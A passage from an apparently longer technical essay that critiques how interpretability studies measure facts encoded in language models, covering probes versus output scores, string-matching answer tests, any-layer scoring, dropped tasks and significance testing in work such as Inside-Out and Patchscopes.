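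The main experiment covered about 1,700 questions and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and used another language model to judge which were correct. They added the true answer by hand if it was not in the sample. The probe had a higher average $K$ than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, and it did well enough on Llama to explain most of that model's smaller gap.

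In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when the test also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1%.

Neither chance nor a preference for likely answers can explain this result. The study's counts imply more than 200 distinct wrong candidates per question about spouses, so a random ranking would put the true answer first less than 0.5% of the time. The correct answers in the probe's training data were the model's own first choices, so a probe that had learned to favour likely answers would have given a low rank to an answer the model never generated.

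The study's results can also be used to estimate what a correctness filter would have discarded. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and a filter based on those answers would keep only those questions. When the true answer was among the candidates, the probe ranked it first on 32.0% of all questions. At least a third of the probe's successes were therefore on questions the filter would discard, even if the probe was right on every question the filter would keep. Ranking candidates is easier than reading a fact out of an activation without a list, so other readout methods may recover fewer facts.

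Gekhman and colleagues also filtered their questions in ways that affect the size of the gap. They kept four of 24 relations: spouse, author, manufacturer and record label. Answers to these are hard to guess and have one clear level of detail, whereas a city and a country can both be correct answers to a question about location. They also dropped questions that contained the answer, questions with more than one listed answer, and questions on which the judge made a labelling error.

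They also dropped about 8% of questions because every sampled answer was correct, which left no wrong answer for comparison. They note that they could have set $K$ to 1 for these questions instead. That would have made the relative gap smaller. For example, if the best external score averages 0.50 and the probe averages 0.70, the gap is 40%. Including the 8% raises the averages to 0.54 and 0.72 and reduces the gap to 34%.

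The study uses a correctness filter only for the probe's training data. The researchers trained the probe on questions the model answers correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Without this step, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question, which doesn't help it choose between answers. The study did not filter the test questions this way. If it had, it could not have found any answers that the model never generates.

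### What a probe's success on unstated facts shows

Researchers disagree about how to explain results like the 9%. The probe may be using knowledge that the model's outputs don't reveal, as Gekhman and colleagues conclude. The model may also be able to state these facts under a better prompt. Or the probe may have learned what correct answers tend to look like. This last explanation matters most for filtering, because the model may never have stored the fact, in which case the filter was right to remove it. Under the other two, the filter has discarded a fact that the model encodes.

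#### Better prompts

Calderon and colleagues suggest that when knowledge seems accessible only through a model's internals, the model's recall of it may depend on context. Their results support this view. In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the model had not recalled directly, but no more than 20% of the facts it had not encoded.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning lets a model correctly answer simple factual questions that it effectively cannot answer otherwise. However, a model that makes up facts while reasoning is more likely to give a false final answer. The 1,000 samples in *Inside-Out* were short answers without reasoning. They show that the model almost never gives the true answer under that prompt, but another prompt might still elicit it.

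The definition of hidden knowledge is open to this objection because it requires the internal score to beat every possible external score. An experiment can test only a few, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three.

#### A misplaced cut-off

A model can also fail to express what it has computed because its cut-off between two answers is in the wrong place. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A filter that kept only the items the model answered correctly would keep every valid conclusion and discard every invalid one, even though the model's answers don't distinguish between them.

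A probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance. But the difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" already gave an AUC of 0.887. The model favoured "yes" for every conclusion, but more strongly for valid ones, so moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt instead raised it to 81.4%. In a related model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

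Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. This fits their task but doesn't fully explain the results in *Inside-Out*. $K$ compares answers to the same question, and moving a cut-off doesn't change their order. P(True) also comes from the model's output scores for two options, much like the "yes" and "no" scores that Villuri and colleagues use, and the probe still ranked answers better in all 12 comparisons. The tasks may account for the difference, since Villuri and colleagues gave the model all the information it needed in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues asked it to recall obscure facts.

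#### Plausible answers

Villuri and colleagues also tested a probe on conclusions with the premises removed. Nothing in the input then determines whether the conclusion follows, yet the probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Much of the probe's success therefore came from the wording of the conclusions. The effect was strongest when false conclusions were made by adding a negation, where the probe reached 0.933 without premises. When false conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe reached only 0.592 without premises, compared with 0.915 with them.

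To remove such cues completely, they gave the model a list of moves on a grid and asked whether a stated final position was correct. A probe given only the position did no better than chance. When the moves were included, the probe reached 0.704 and the output scores reached 0.587 on routes of two or three steps. In this case, the activations did contain information that the output scores did not reflect.

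*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for caution. It repeated an influential experiment in which a probe separates true statements from false ones. Some of the original false statements were absurd, such as one about zebras flying. The best probe for Llama 2 7B had an average accuracy of about 83% on the original data. When probes were tested on the model's own answers to trivia questions it got right about half the time, average accuracy was below 60%. Questions that the model answers this inconsistently are probably the hardest cases for a probe, but they are also the ones where a probe would be most useful.

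In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) similarly found, across 16 open models, that common probing methods did not give a reliable measure of truth that transferred between settings. These methods sometimes did worse than prompting the model.

*Inside-Out* avoids the most obvious form of this problem because the model itself produced the wrong answers, but a subtler form is still possible. If a model doesn't know who wrote a book, many of its guesses may be invented names, and the true author may stand out as a real person. Running the probe on the answers without the question would show how much of the 9% depends on cues like this.

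#### Easy and difficult questions

Probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly can succeed by detecting which questions are easy. In an experiment in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict each other's correctness. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. When the researchers left only the questions, the two models were about equally good, which suggests that neither had special access to its own knowledge.

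Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this kind of comparison can hide real differences. The models they studied agreed on about 80% of factual questions, meaning both were right or both were wrong, so a probe trained on one model's activations can predict another model's success quite well. Where the models disagreed, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. The activations thus seem to contain a little information about a model's own factual knowledge.

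This criticism applies less to *Inside-Out*, where the probe ranks several answers to one question. The question's difficulty is the same for every answer, so the probe can't use it to rank them.

#### Probe scores before and after filtering

Few studies report a probe's score both with and without a correctness filter. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does so for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Probes trained to tell true answers from false ones consistently scored higher on the questions the model answered correctly than on the full set. The comparison can't separate two possible reasons for this: the filter may remove facts that the model doesn't encode, or encoded facts may be harder to read out when the model fails to state them.

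Haller and colleagues then made the statements less familiar by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them. The probes' scores fell at nearly the same rate on the filtered questions as on the full set. A model's correct answer to one version of a question therefore doesn't indicate that its activations will represent the fact equally well in other text. This matters for experiments like the one in *Patchscopes*, which filters facts with one prompt and takes the activations from different passages.

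## Testing whether generated text contains the answer

When a model completes a filter prompt or a patching readout produces its output, the evaluator must decide whether the text gives the right answer. The usual rule is the containment test, which counts the text as correct if the target answer appears anywhere in it. If the target is "yen", "the yen, which Japan adopted in 1871" passes. The test takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text. But it compares strings, not meanings, so some wrong answers pass and some right ones fail.

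### Choices within the test

The amount of text searched can change the result, because a long output may name several possible answers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues search 20 tokens. In one example, Li and colleagues took an activation from a passage about game controllers, with "Sony" as the target, and patched it into a prompt about the company that developed the product. Llama 3 called the product "a Sony exclusive" and went on to discuss the owners of PlayStation, Xbox and Nintendo Switch. The first 20 tokens name only Sony, but the full text also names Microsoft and Nintendo, so a search of the full text would have found a match with any of the three as the target.

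In another output, the target was "Apple" and the text described a software update without saying who made it. "Apple" appeared about 20 tokens in, as part of "Apple Watch", so whether the output passes the test depends on where the evaluator cuts off the text.

A short token limit penalises models that give long answers. Li and colleagues point out that a chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer, whereas a patching readout continues the target prompt directly.

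Tests differ in how closely the strings must match. Li and colleagues ignore capitalization. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), a study of how chat models respond when users challenge their answers, also removes articles and extra spaces, accepts any listed alias, and requires whole words to match. Tran also passes an answer that is only part of the target. This helps when a model gives only a surname, but it lets "December" pass when the target is "December 20".

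The strictest rule is exact match, which requires the whole output to equal the target. It works only if the model answers in a few words and adds nothing else.

### Wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail

The invented examples below show how a plain substring test and a whole-word test handle some common cases. Both ignore case.

| Target | Generated text | Right answer? | Substring test | Whole-word test |
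|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | "Barcelona, Madrid or Seville" | No | Pass | Pass |
| euro | "the krone, an old European currency" | No | Pass | Fail |
| won | "the yen, which won back its value" | No | Pass | Pass |
| dollar | "Canadian dollars" | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| United States dollar | "the US dollar" | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| Tokyo, Japan | "Tokyo" | Yes | Fail | Fail |

Whole-word matching removes the error with "European" but creates one with "dollars". Neither rule detects that a list of three cities doesn't answer the question, or distinguishes the verb "won" from the currency.

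Some of these errors appear in published experiments. Li and colleagues tested Ministral on made-up facts about invented people, which the reading model could not have known. The Patchscope scored one correct answer, but the researchers found that the target was only part of a longer word. In another test, they patched an activation from a passage about a New Zealand coin into the prompt "The monetary unit of". The output named the peso and then the US dollar. A benchmark that stores New Zealand's currency as "dollar" would count this as correct.

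Negation causes a similar problem. Tran notes that an answer passes the containment test even when it names the target only to reject it, as in "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper". Tran searched most models' answers for negating phrases and had a language model read Mistral's longer answers in full.

Correct answers fail the string match mainly because things have more than one name. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which trains probes on models' activations, gives the example of a target stored as "Federal Bureau of Investigation" when the model writes "the FBI" or "F.B.I." A list of aliases helps, but someone has to think of every variant. Gekhman and colleagues note that string matching can also misjudge answers that are more or less specific than the target.

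### How often the test is wrong

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compared the containment test with human graders on nine models' answers to 400 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset that lists acceptable answers to each question. The table shows the share of answers counted as correct for four of the models. One column shows the results when GPT-4 Turbo graded each answer by comparing it with the list.

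| Model answering | Human graders | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Containment | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5% | 60.5% | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 56.5% | 59.0% | 46.3% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.8% | 56.5% | 44.0% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 58.3% |

The containment score understated the accuracy of all nine models by 10 to 22 percentage points. Each gap is the share of answers that were right but failed the test, minus the share that were wrong but passed, so the test wrongly rejected at least that share of answers. It rejected at least 17% of the right answers from every model, and at least 30% of those from Llama 2 7B chat.

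These rates may not apply to readout benchmarks. The TriviaQA questions come with lists of aliases, and a benchmark that stores only one string per fact could reject more correct answers. But many of its targets, such as sports and colours, have only one common name.

The scores were too low, but they ranked the nine models almost exactly as the human graders did (rank correlation 0.99). *CUS-QA* (2025), a question-answering benchmark about local knowledge, reports a similar pattern for measures of text overlap. Systems' average scores on these measures correlated above 0.85 with human judgments of correctness, which the study attributes to the many names among the answers. The measures were less reliable for single answers.

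A correctness filter keeps or drops facts one at a time, so it depends on those single answers. Reliable rankings of chat models also don't guarantee a fair comparison between readout methods. A patching readout can lose points for writing "US dollar" instead of "United States dollar", but a probe can't, because it picks a label from a fixed list.

### Using a language model as the judge

A language model can judge whether an answer means the same as the target. Gekhman and colleagues label answers this way, and so does *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Both studies use the labels to train probes as well as to score them, so the judge's errors can affect what the probes learn.

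Thakur and colleagues measured agreement with human graders using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The containment test scored 0.64 and exact match scored 0.47. The best judges, including Llama 3 70B, scored 0.88. Human graders scored 0.96 against their own majority vote.

Model judges make different errors from the containment test. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. It also rejected about 90% of answers that listed too many names, so it catches most of the lists that the containment test wrongly accepts. But it rejected only 34% of answers that gave too little detail, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI", and Llama 3 70B rejected only 23%. The containment test correctly rejects "Edward" because it does not contain "Edward VI".

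Weaker judges were much less reliable. Some accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question, and some rejected answers copied word for word from the list of correct ones. Most judges also tended to accept an answer when they were unsure.

Newer judges are not always this lenient. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, compared the open model GPT-OSS-120B with human graders on 3,313 list items. The model and the graders agreed on 92.8%, and the model's overall scores were slightly lower than the humans'. A judge still needs checking on the data at hand. Tran set a minimum accuracy for a model judge in advance and kept the containment test as the main measure because the judge fell short.

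### Scoring only the first token

Methods that produce a single set of token probabilities, such as the logit lens and linear relational embeddings, don't generate a full answer. So researchers usually compare only the most probable token with the first token of the target, as Hernandez and colleagues do.

Rohweder and colleagues show this problem in the relation between people and the universities they attended. OLMo-3-7B's first token is "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the Hernandez dataset. When a study scores a readout against the model's own prediction, "University" counts as a match for all 54. A readout that ignored the activation and always returned "University" would score 59% without identifying where anyone studied.

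For each relation, the researchers calculated a collapse rate, which is the share of distinct objects that have the same first token as another object. The rate exceeds 25% in 6 of the 47 relations and is highest for people's mothers (61%), their fathers (58%) and universities (45%).

A relation can have a high collapse rate and still be hard to guess. If 100 objects form 50 pairs, and each pair shares a first token that no other pair has, the collapse rate is 100%, but a readout that always returns the same token is right for only 2% of the objects. Parents' names are probably closer to this case, since they have many different first tokens. Universities are a more serious problem because so many of their names start with the same token.

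First-token scoring can also be too strict. If the target is "dollar" and the top token is "US", the readout counts as wrong even if the model was about to write "US dollar". Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers. A patching readout generates enough text for this, but a method that reads one vector may not be able to produce a complete answer, because a vector can predict the next token without containing the rest of the answer.

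### Counting an answer from any layer

A patching readout can insert an activation at any target layer, and the generated text may differ depending on the layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues try every target layer and count a fact as correctly read out if at least one of the texts contains the object. The probe makes only one prediction per source layer, the object to which it assigns the highest probability.

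Extra attempts raise the score even if the activation contains nothing useful. Suppose each text has a probability $p$ of containing the target by accident, and the $L$ target layers are independent. One text misses the target with probability $1-p$, and all $L$ texts miss it with probability $(1-p)^L$. The probability that at least one contains it is therefore

$$P(\text{any layer}) = 1-(1-p)^L.$$

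GPT-J has 28 layers. With $p = 2\%$, the formula gives about 43%. With $p = 10\%$, roughly the success rate of random guessing among ten possible answers, it gives 95%.

In practice, the layers are not independent, because all 28 texts come from the same activation, prompt and model. Neighbouring target layers often produce similar text, so if one misses the answer, the next probably will too. If all the layers always succeeded or failed together, the any-layer score would be 2%. Whatever the dependence, that score can't exceed 56%, the sum of the layers' separate probabilities.

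The success rate also varies between layers, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues found it was highest when both the source and target layers were early or in the middle of the model. If the evaluator patches into a late layer, the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder "x". Later tokens can still draw on those earlier activations, so the model can write about "x" instead of the patched activation.

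Differences between facts lower the any-layer score further. If half the facts have a 4% chance per layer and the other half have no chance, the average is still 2%, but the score is only about 34% even if the layers are independent.

Li and colleagues report scores under both rules for the same six relations. In the any-layer version, they patch each source layer into every target layer and average the results over source layers 1 to 15. In the single-layer version, they patch source layer 15 into the first layer only.

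| Relation | Llama 3, any layer | Llama 3, single layer | Ministral, any layer | Ministral, single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 31% | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| Food and country | 21% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Athlete and position | 41% | 8% | 22% | 5% |
| Athlete and sport | 73% | 16% | 61% | 17% |
| Product and company | 32% | 7% | 47% | 17% |
| Star and constellation | 28% | 6% | 15% | 1% |

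The average falls from 38% to about 10% for Llama 3 and from 27% to about 9% for Ministral. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different single-layer scores for Llama 3, averaging about 12%.) The any-layer rule can't be the only reason for the drop, because the source layers also differ. Layer 15 may be a worse source than some earlier layers, and another fixed target layer might have worked better than the first. Separating these effects would require the single-layer score for every pair of source and target layers.

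The layers are far from independent. Llama 3 has 32 layers, so if they were independent, a success rate of 10% per layer would give an any-layer score of about 97%. The actual score is 38%, which is what four or five independent attempts would produce.

To test the effect of extra attempts without using activations, Li and colleagues also gave a text-only model as many attempts as the Patchscope had on shuffled facts about invented people. Its scores came close to the Patchscope's.

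Small differences between any-layer scores also warrant caution because the way an experiment is run can change the scores. When Li and colleagues ran the same experiment one step at a time instead of in parallel, the Llama 3 average rose from 38% to 49%.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues use an even more generous rule in their experiment on two-step questions, counting a question as correct if any combination of source and target layer produces the answer. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so each question has up to 1,600 attempts. The Patchscope answered 23 of the 46 questions correctly, compared with 9 for an ordinary prompt with one attempt. Accidental matches probably don't explain the whole gain, because the successes were concentrated in target layers 6 to 16. Choosing one combination of layers on separate questions and then testing it on these 46 would give a fairer comparison.

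### Errors in the filter and errors in the score

The *Patchscopes* experiment uses the containment test both to filter facts and to score readouts, and the same error affects filtering and scoring differently.

An error in the score changes the accuracy figure directly. Let $a$ be the share of facts for which the readout really gives the right answer, $f$ the share of right answers that the test rejects, and $q$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

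$$m = a(1-f) + (1-a)q.$$

If $a$ is 60%, $f$ is 20% and $q$ is 1%, the measured accuracy is about 48%. The any-layer rule changes both error rates. With 28 texts to search, at least one is more likely to use the listed name, so $f$ falls. But an accidental match also becomes more likely, and if the layers are independent, a $q$ of 1% per text rises to about 25%. If $f$ falls to 5% and $q$ rises to 25%, the measured accuracy is 67%, so the any-layer rule can turn an underestimate of $a$ into an overestimate.

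Filter errors change the measured accuracy only if the facts wrongly kept or removed are easier or harder to read out than the rest. Suppose a model states 60 of 100 facts correctly, but for 12 of them it uses a name the benchmark doesn't list. For two of the other 40 facts, the model is wrong but its text happens to contain the target. A containment filter keeps 50 facts, 48 that the model got right and two that matched by accident.

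Now suppose a readout recovers 45 of the 60 facts, including 9 of the 12 with unlisted names, and uses the same unlisted names. It recovers neither of the two accidental facts, but its text for both again contains the target by accident. The table compares containment with a perfect judge in each role.

| Filter | Score | Facts kept | Counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | Perfect judge | 60 | 45 | 75% |
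| Containment | Perfect judge | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| Perfect judge | Containment | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Containment | Containment | 50 | 38 | 76% |

Containment lowers the measured accuracy by 3 points when used only as the filter and by 15 when used only as the score. When it is used as both, the measured accuracy is close to the true 75%, but only because the filter has already removed the facts that the score would have marked wrong, which reduces coverage from 60% to 50%. Accidental matches remain because a target that is easy to match by accident can pass both the filter and the score.

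## Dropping tasks with few examples

The correctness filter may leave hundreds of facts for one relation and only a dozen for another, and an evaluator may drop the relations with few facts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues required at least 15 datapoints per task, and their main results table covers 12 of the 33 relations they started with. Their appendix gives scores for seven more. Comparing the two tables shows how much the choice of tasks affects the result.

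### Why evaluators set a minimum

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation. They divided each relation's facts into three parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other two. A relation with 15 facts therefore leaves ten for training. In GPT-J, each fact is represented by an activation of 4,096 numbers, according to the model's documentation, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*. A linear classifier can almost always separate ten points in that many dimensions, whatever their labels, so a perfect fit to the training facts is not evidence that the probe will work on new ones.

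Small relations also give noisy scores. If the $n$ facts are a random sample from a larger set on which the readout has accuracy $a$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 13 percentage points for 15 facts and under 3 points for 366. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples. A readout that recovers 8 of 15 facts has an interval from 30% to 75%.

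A minimum of 15 facts therefore removes only the worst cases. Narrowing the confidence interval to 10 points on either side takes about 96 facts, and eight of the 12 relations in the main table have fewer, according to Hernandez and colleagues' counts for GPT-J. Another option is to keep small relations and warn readers about them, as Rohweder and colleagues do for relations with as few as 19 facts. Their linear readout matched the model's answer for the capital cities of 21 of 24 countries (87.5%), with an interval from 69% to 96%.

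A fixed minimum is also stricter for small relations. A relation with $N$ original facts is kept if at least $15/N$ of them pass the filter. That is 50% for a relation with 30 facts, but only 1.5% for the 991 facts about people's fathers. A relation's size depends mostly on how the dataset was built. Hernandez and colleagues took their factual relations from existing collections, some of which list hundreds of people or landmarks, and wrote the commonsense relations themselves, with 30 to 76 facts each. Among the small relations, the minimum tends to keep those that the model answers well, including those where it can easily guess the answer.

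### Seven tasks with a probe score of zero

On the 12 tasks in the main table of *Patchscopes*, the probe averages 38% accuracy and the Patchscope averages 56%. On all 19 tasks in the appendix, the averages are 24% and 51%. The Patchscope is significantly better on 6 of the 12 tasks and on 13 of the 19.

The probe scored zero on all seven additional tasks, while the Patchscope's scores ranged from 14% on identifying where people in a given job work to 68% on identifying a country's largest city. Leaving these tasks out of the main table raised the probe's average by 14 points and the Patchscope's by only 5. The omission therefore made the new method's advantage over the baseline look smaller.

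The zeros arise because a probe can only output answers that appear in its training data. Each country has a different capital, so when the evaluator holds out France for testing, no country in the training set has the label "Paris". The probe therefore outputs another city and is always wrong, however clearly the activation represents Paris.

The same reasoning gives the highest score a probe could reach on any relation. Suppose object $o$ is the answer to $m_o$ of the $n$ facts, and the evaluator assigns facts to the three parts at random. A held-out fact is unanswerable if all the other $m_o - 1$ facts with the same object are in the same part. The probability of this is about $(1/3)^{m_o-1}$, so on average

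$$\text{highest possible accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_o m_o\left(1 - 3^{-(m_o-1)}\right).$$

An object that occurs once contributes nothing. One that occurs twice is answerable two-thirds of the time, and one that occurs three times is answerable eight-ninths of the time.

This limit also affects tasks in the main table. Ghandeharioun and colleagues list 14 classes for country currency. If those 14 currencies cover 19 countries, roughly the number that GPT-J gets right in the test by Hernandez and colleagues, the limit is between 31% and 35%, depending on which countries share a currency. The probe scored 18% and the Patchscope 51%. With that limit, the probe could not have matched the Patchscope even if the activations contained perfect information about currencies.

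A score of zero reflects a limitation of probes, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues present their method's freedom from a fixed list of answers as an advantage. But the score is not evidence of what the activations contain or whether a linear method could read it. The linear readout of Hernandez and colleagues can return any token in the vocabulary. On the same model, GPT-J, it matched the model's answer for 84% to 87% of capitals, depending on the wording of the prompt.

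Given the zeros, the evaluators must have kept passages about the same subject together when they divided the data into training and test sets, which is the correct way to test a probe on new facts. They sampled up to five passages per fact. If one passage about France had been in the training set and another in the test set, the probe could have learned to give "Paris" for activations similar to those from the France passage, and would surely have got some capitals right.

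### Does the minimum explain the omissions?

*Patchscopes* describes its exclusion rule in two ways. The first only requires a task to have at least 15 samples. The second excludes tasks where the probe "fails completely due to insufficient number of training examples", and explains that these tasks have fewer than 15 datapoints. An evaluator can apply a size rule before running any readout, but a rule about the probe's failure depends on the results and ensures that the baseline has some success on every task in the table.

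The 15 datapoints are most likely facts, as are the 1,453 in total. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that 6 of their 12 tasks have fewer than 40 datapoints, and according to Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J gets fewer than 40 facts right in exactly 6 of the 12.

By these same counts, a minimum of 15 correct facts would keep 29 of the 34 factual and commonsense relations in the dataset. It would keep all seven tasks with a probe score of zero, which average from 15.5 correct facts for largest cities to 206 for fathers. It would drop the two tasks about the colour of fruit, which average 10 and 12, although both are in the main table.

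The counts can't settle the question, because the filter in *Patchscopes* gives no solved examples and checks more than the first token of the answer. The experiment also needs a passage that mentions the subject. Capitals average 16 correct facts, so a small difference would bring the number below 15. For fathers, the number would have to fall from 206 to 14 or fewer. This is possible, because a first token like "John" is much easier to get right than a full name, but fewer than 2% of the original 991 facts would remain.

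The remaining 14 of the 33 relations have no score in either table. They include most of the largest relations in the dataset: people's mothers, native languages, occupations and instruments, the continents and countries of landmarks, and company headquarters. GPT-J gets about 2,950 facts from these seven relations right in the test by Hernandez and colleagues, more than twice as many as in the 12 tasks of the main table. A minimum of 15 examples is unlikely to explain why all seven are missing, though one of them may never have been part of the experiment, which used 25 of the dataset's 26 factual relations.

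### Relations with few possible answers

Some relations, unlike capitals, have far fewer answers than subjects, which makes them easy for a probe. The table shows the average number of subjects per answer in the unfiltered dataset, from Rohweder and colleagues, and the accuracies from *Patchscopes* for the 11 relations that appear in both.

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Probe | Patchscope | In main table |
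|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and father | 1.0 | 0% | 25% | No |
| Superhero and real name | 1.0 | 0% | 28% | No |
| Country and capital | 1.0 | 0% | 62% | No |
| Country and largest city | 1.0 | 0% | 68% | No |
| Superhero and archenemy | 1.1 | 0% | 42% | No |
| Company and chief executive | 1.0 | 5% | 48% | Yes |
| Country and currency | 1.3 | 18% | 51% | Yes |
| Star and constellation | 11.7 | 18% | 18% | Yes |
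| Product and company | 17.4 | 59% | 63% | Yes |
| Athlete and sport | 63.6 | 54% | 46% | Yes |
| Athlete and position | 68.0 | 76% | 72% | Yes |

The probe's accuracy rises with the number of subjects per answer, while the Patchscope's shows no clear pattern. The Patchscope has a large lead only where most answers are unique. The probe scores zero on tasks with unique answers, except for chief executives, presumably because a few names in the filtered data belong to more than one company.

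The 14 relations without scores include several where a probe would probably have done well, such as the continents of landmarks, the instruments musicians play (on average, 86 musicians per instrument) and people's native languages (31 people per language). Leaving out these relations may have hurt the probe, while leaving out the seven zero-score tasks helped it, so the net effect of all 21 omissions on the comparison is unknown.

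High accuracy on a relation with few answers can also be weak evidence about the activations. Rohweder and colleagues used their readout of what a model associates with a name, described earlier, to predict how often a linear readout would match the model's own answer on each relation. The predictions were furthest off on five relations. The linear readout did 29 points better than predicted on the gender of first names and 24 points better on the continents of landmarks, but 38 points worse on fathers, 30 worse on mothers and 26 worse on chief executives. Across relations, the actual match rate minus the predicted one rose with the number of subjects per answer (rank correlation 0.60).

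They attribute the high scores to the small number of possible answers. A person's name isn't known mainly for its gender, but with only two options, a readout needs very little information to choose the right one. The low scores come from relations with hundreds of possible answers. The number of answers doesn't fully explain the scores, however, because the linear readout matched the model on 87.5% of capitals, even though they are all different.

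Comparing a method's score with the score from guessing shows how much of it could come from having few possible answers. If 60% of the substances left after filtering are solid at room temperature, a method that always returns "solid" scores 60% without using the activation. Hernandez and colleagues plot the accuracy of random guessing for each relation next to their results. The accuracy tables in *Patchscopes* have no such baseline, so the scores of 74% and 92% on the phase of matter are hard to judge.

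### Averaging by task or by fact

The averages of 38% and 56% give every task the same weight, so one fact about the colour of a fruit counts as much as more than 30 facts about products and the companies that make them. The table instead weights each task by its number of correct facts, which gives a different result. It uses the counts from Hernandez and colleagues because they add up to roughly the total that Ghandeharioun and colleagues report for the 12 tasks.

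| Tasks | Average | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in main table | By task | 38% | 56% |
| 12 in main table | By fact | 47% | 52% |
| 19 in appendix | By task | 24% | 51% |
| 19 in appendix | By fact | 38% | 48% |

The Patchscope leads in all four cases, by margins ranging from under 5 points to 27. The fact-weighted figures for 19 tasks are the least certain, because they assume that about 206 facts about fathers passed the filter.

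The lead on the 12 tasks shrinks because the two methods perform about equally well on four relations (athletes' sports and positions, products, and stars) that contain about 81% of the facts. The six tasks where the Patchscope does significantly better contain only about 14% of the facts.

The average by task describes performance on a typical relation, and the average by fact describes performance on a typical fact in the dataset. Neither describes the model's knowledge in general, because the mix of relations and the number of facts in each depend on what the dataset's creators happened to collect.

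### What counts as an independent observation

A standard error based on the number of datapoints assumes that each one provides new information. Several passages about the same subject provide less. Let $m$ be the number of passages per subject, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes for two passages about the same subject. If every subject has the same number of passages, $n$ passages are worth about as much as

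$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With at most five passages each, the 83 passages for country currency must cover at least 17 countries. If $m$ is 5 and $\rho$ is 0.8, they are worth about 20 independent observations. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is then 11 points, compared with 5.5 if an evaluator treats all 83 as independent.

The significance test in *Patchscopes* has a related problem. It compares the two methods' accuracies at each source layer with a paired t-test, so its observations are layers and not facts. The description of the test mentions a 40-layer model, which fits Vicuna 13B but not GPT-J, for which EleutherAI lists 28 layers. The published results fit neither number exactly. For products, the test gave $t = 1.757$ and $p = 0.091$, which corresponds to 27 pairs of accuracies; 40 pairs would give a $p$ of 0.087. (For stars, the $t$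 value is negative although the Patchscope's average is higher, so one of the entries must be wrong.)

The accuracies at every layer come from the same facts. Suppose an evaluator tests two methods on 16 facts at 27 layers. Method A recovers one more fact than method B at 24 layers, and they tie at the other three. A t-test over layers gives $t \approx 14$, which easily meets the threshold of $p < 10^{-5}$ that the six wins in *Patchscopes* meet. Yet the entire difference could come from a single fact. The test shows that A does better across the layers on these 16 facts, but not that it would do better on others.

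Some of the wins would remain significant in a test over facts, but at least one would not. On chief executives, the Patchscope recovers about 43 of 90 facts and the probe about 5. On the phase of matter, the Patchscope recovers roughly 28 of 30 and the probe roughly 22. Even if the Patchscope recovered every fact that the probe did, an exact test on this six-fact lead would give a $p$ of only 0.03. Ghandeharioun and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, the threshold is about 0.004, so the phase-of-matter win would not be significant.

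### The two-step questions

The experiment on two-step questions in *Patchscopes* kept all its examples, although very few remained after filtering. One question is about the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic. The Patchscope takes the activation of the last token, which should by then represent Microsoft, and inserts it at the token just before the description of the company. This makes the question closer to "The current CEO of Microsoft".

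The 46 questions that passed the filter are only 4% of the original 1,104. With 23 correct answers, the Patchscope's accuracy over the original list could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. The 46 questions cover eight combinations of relations:

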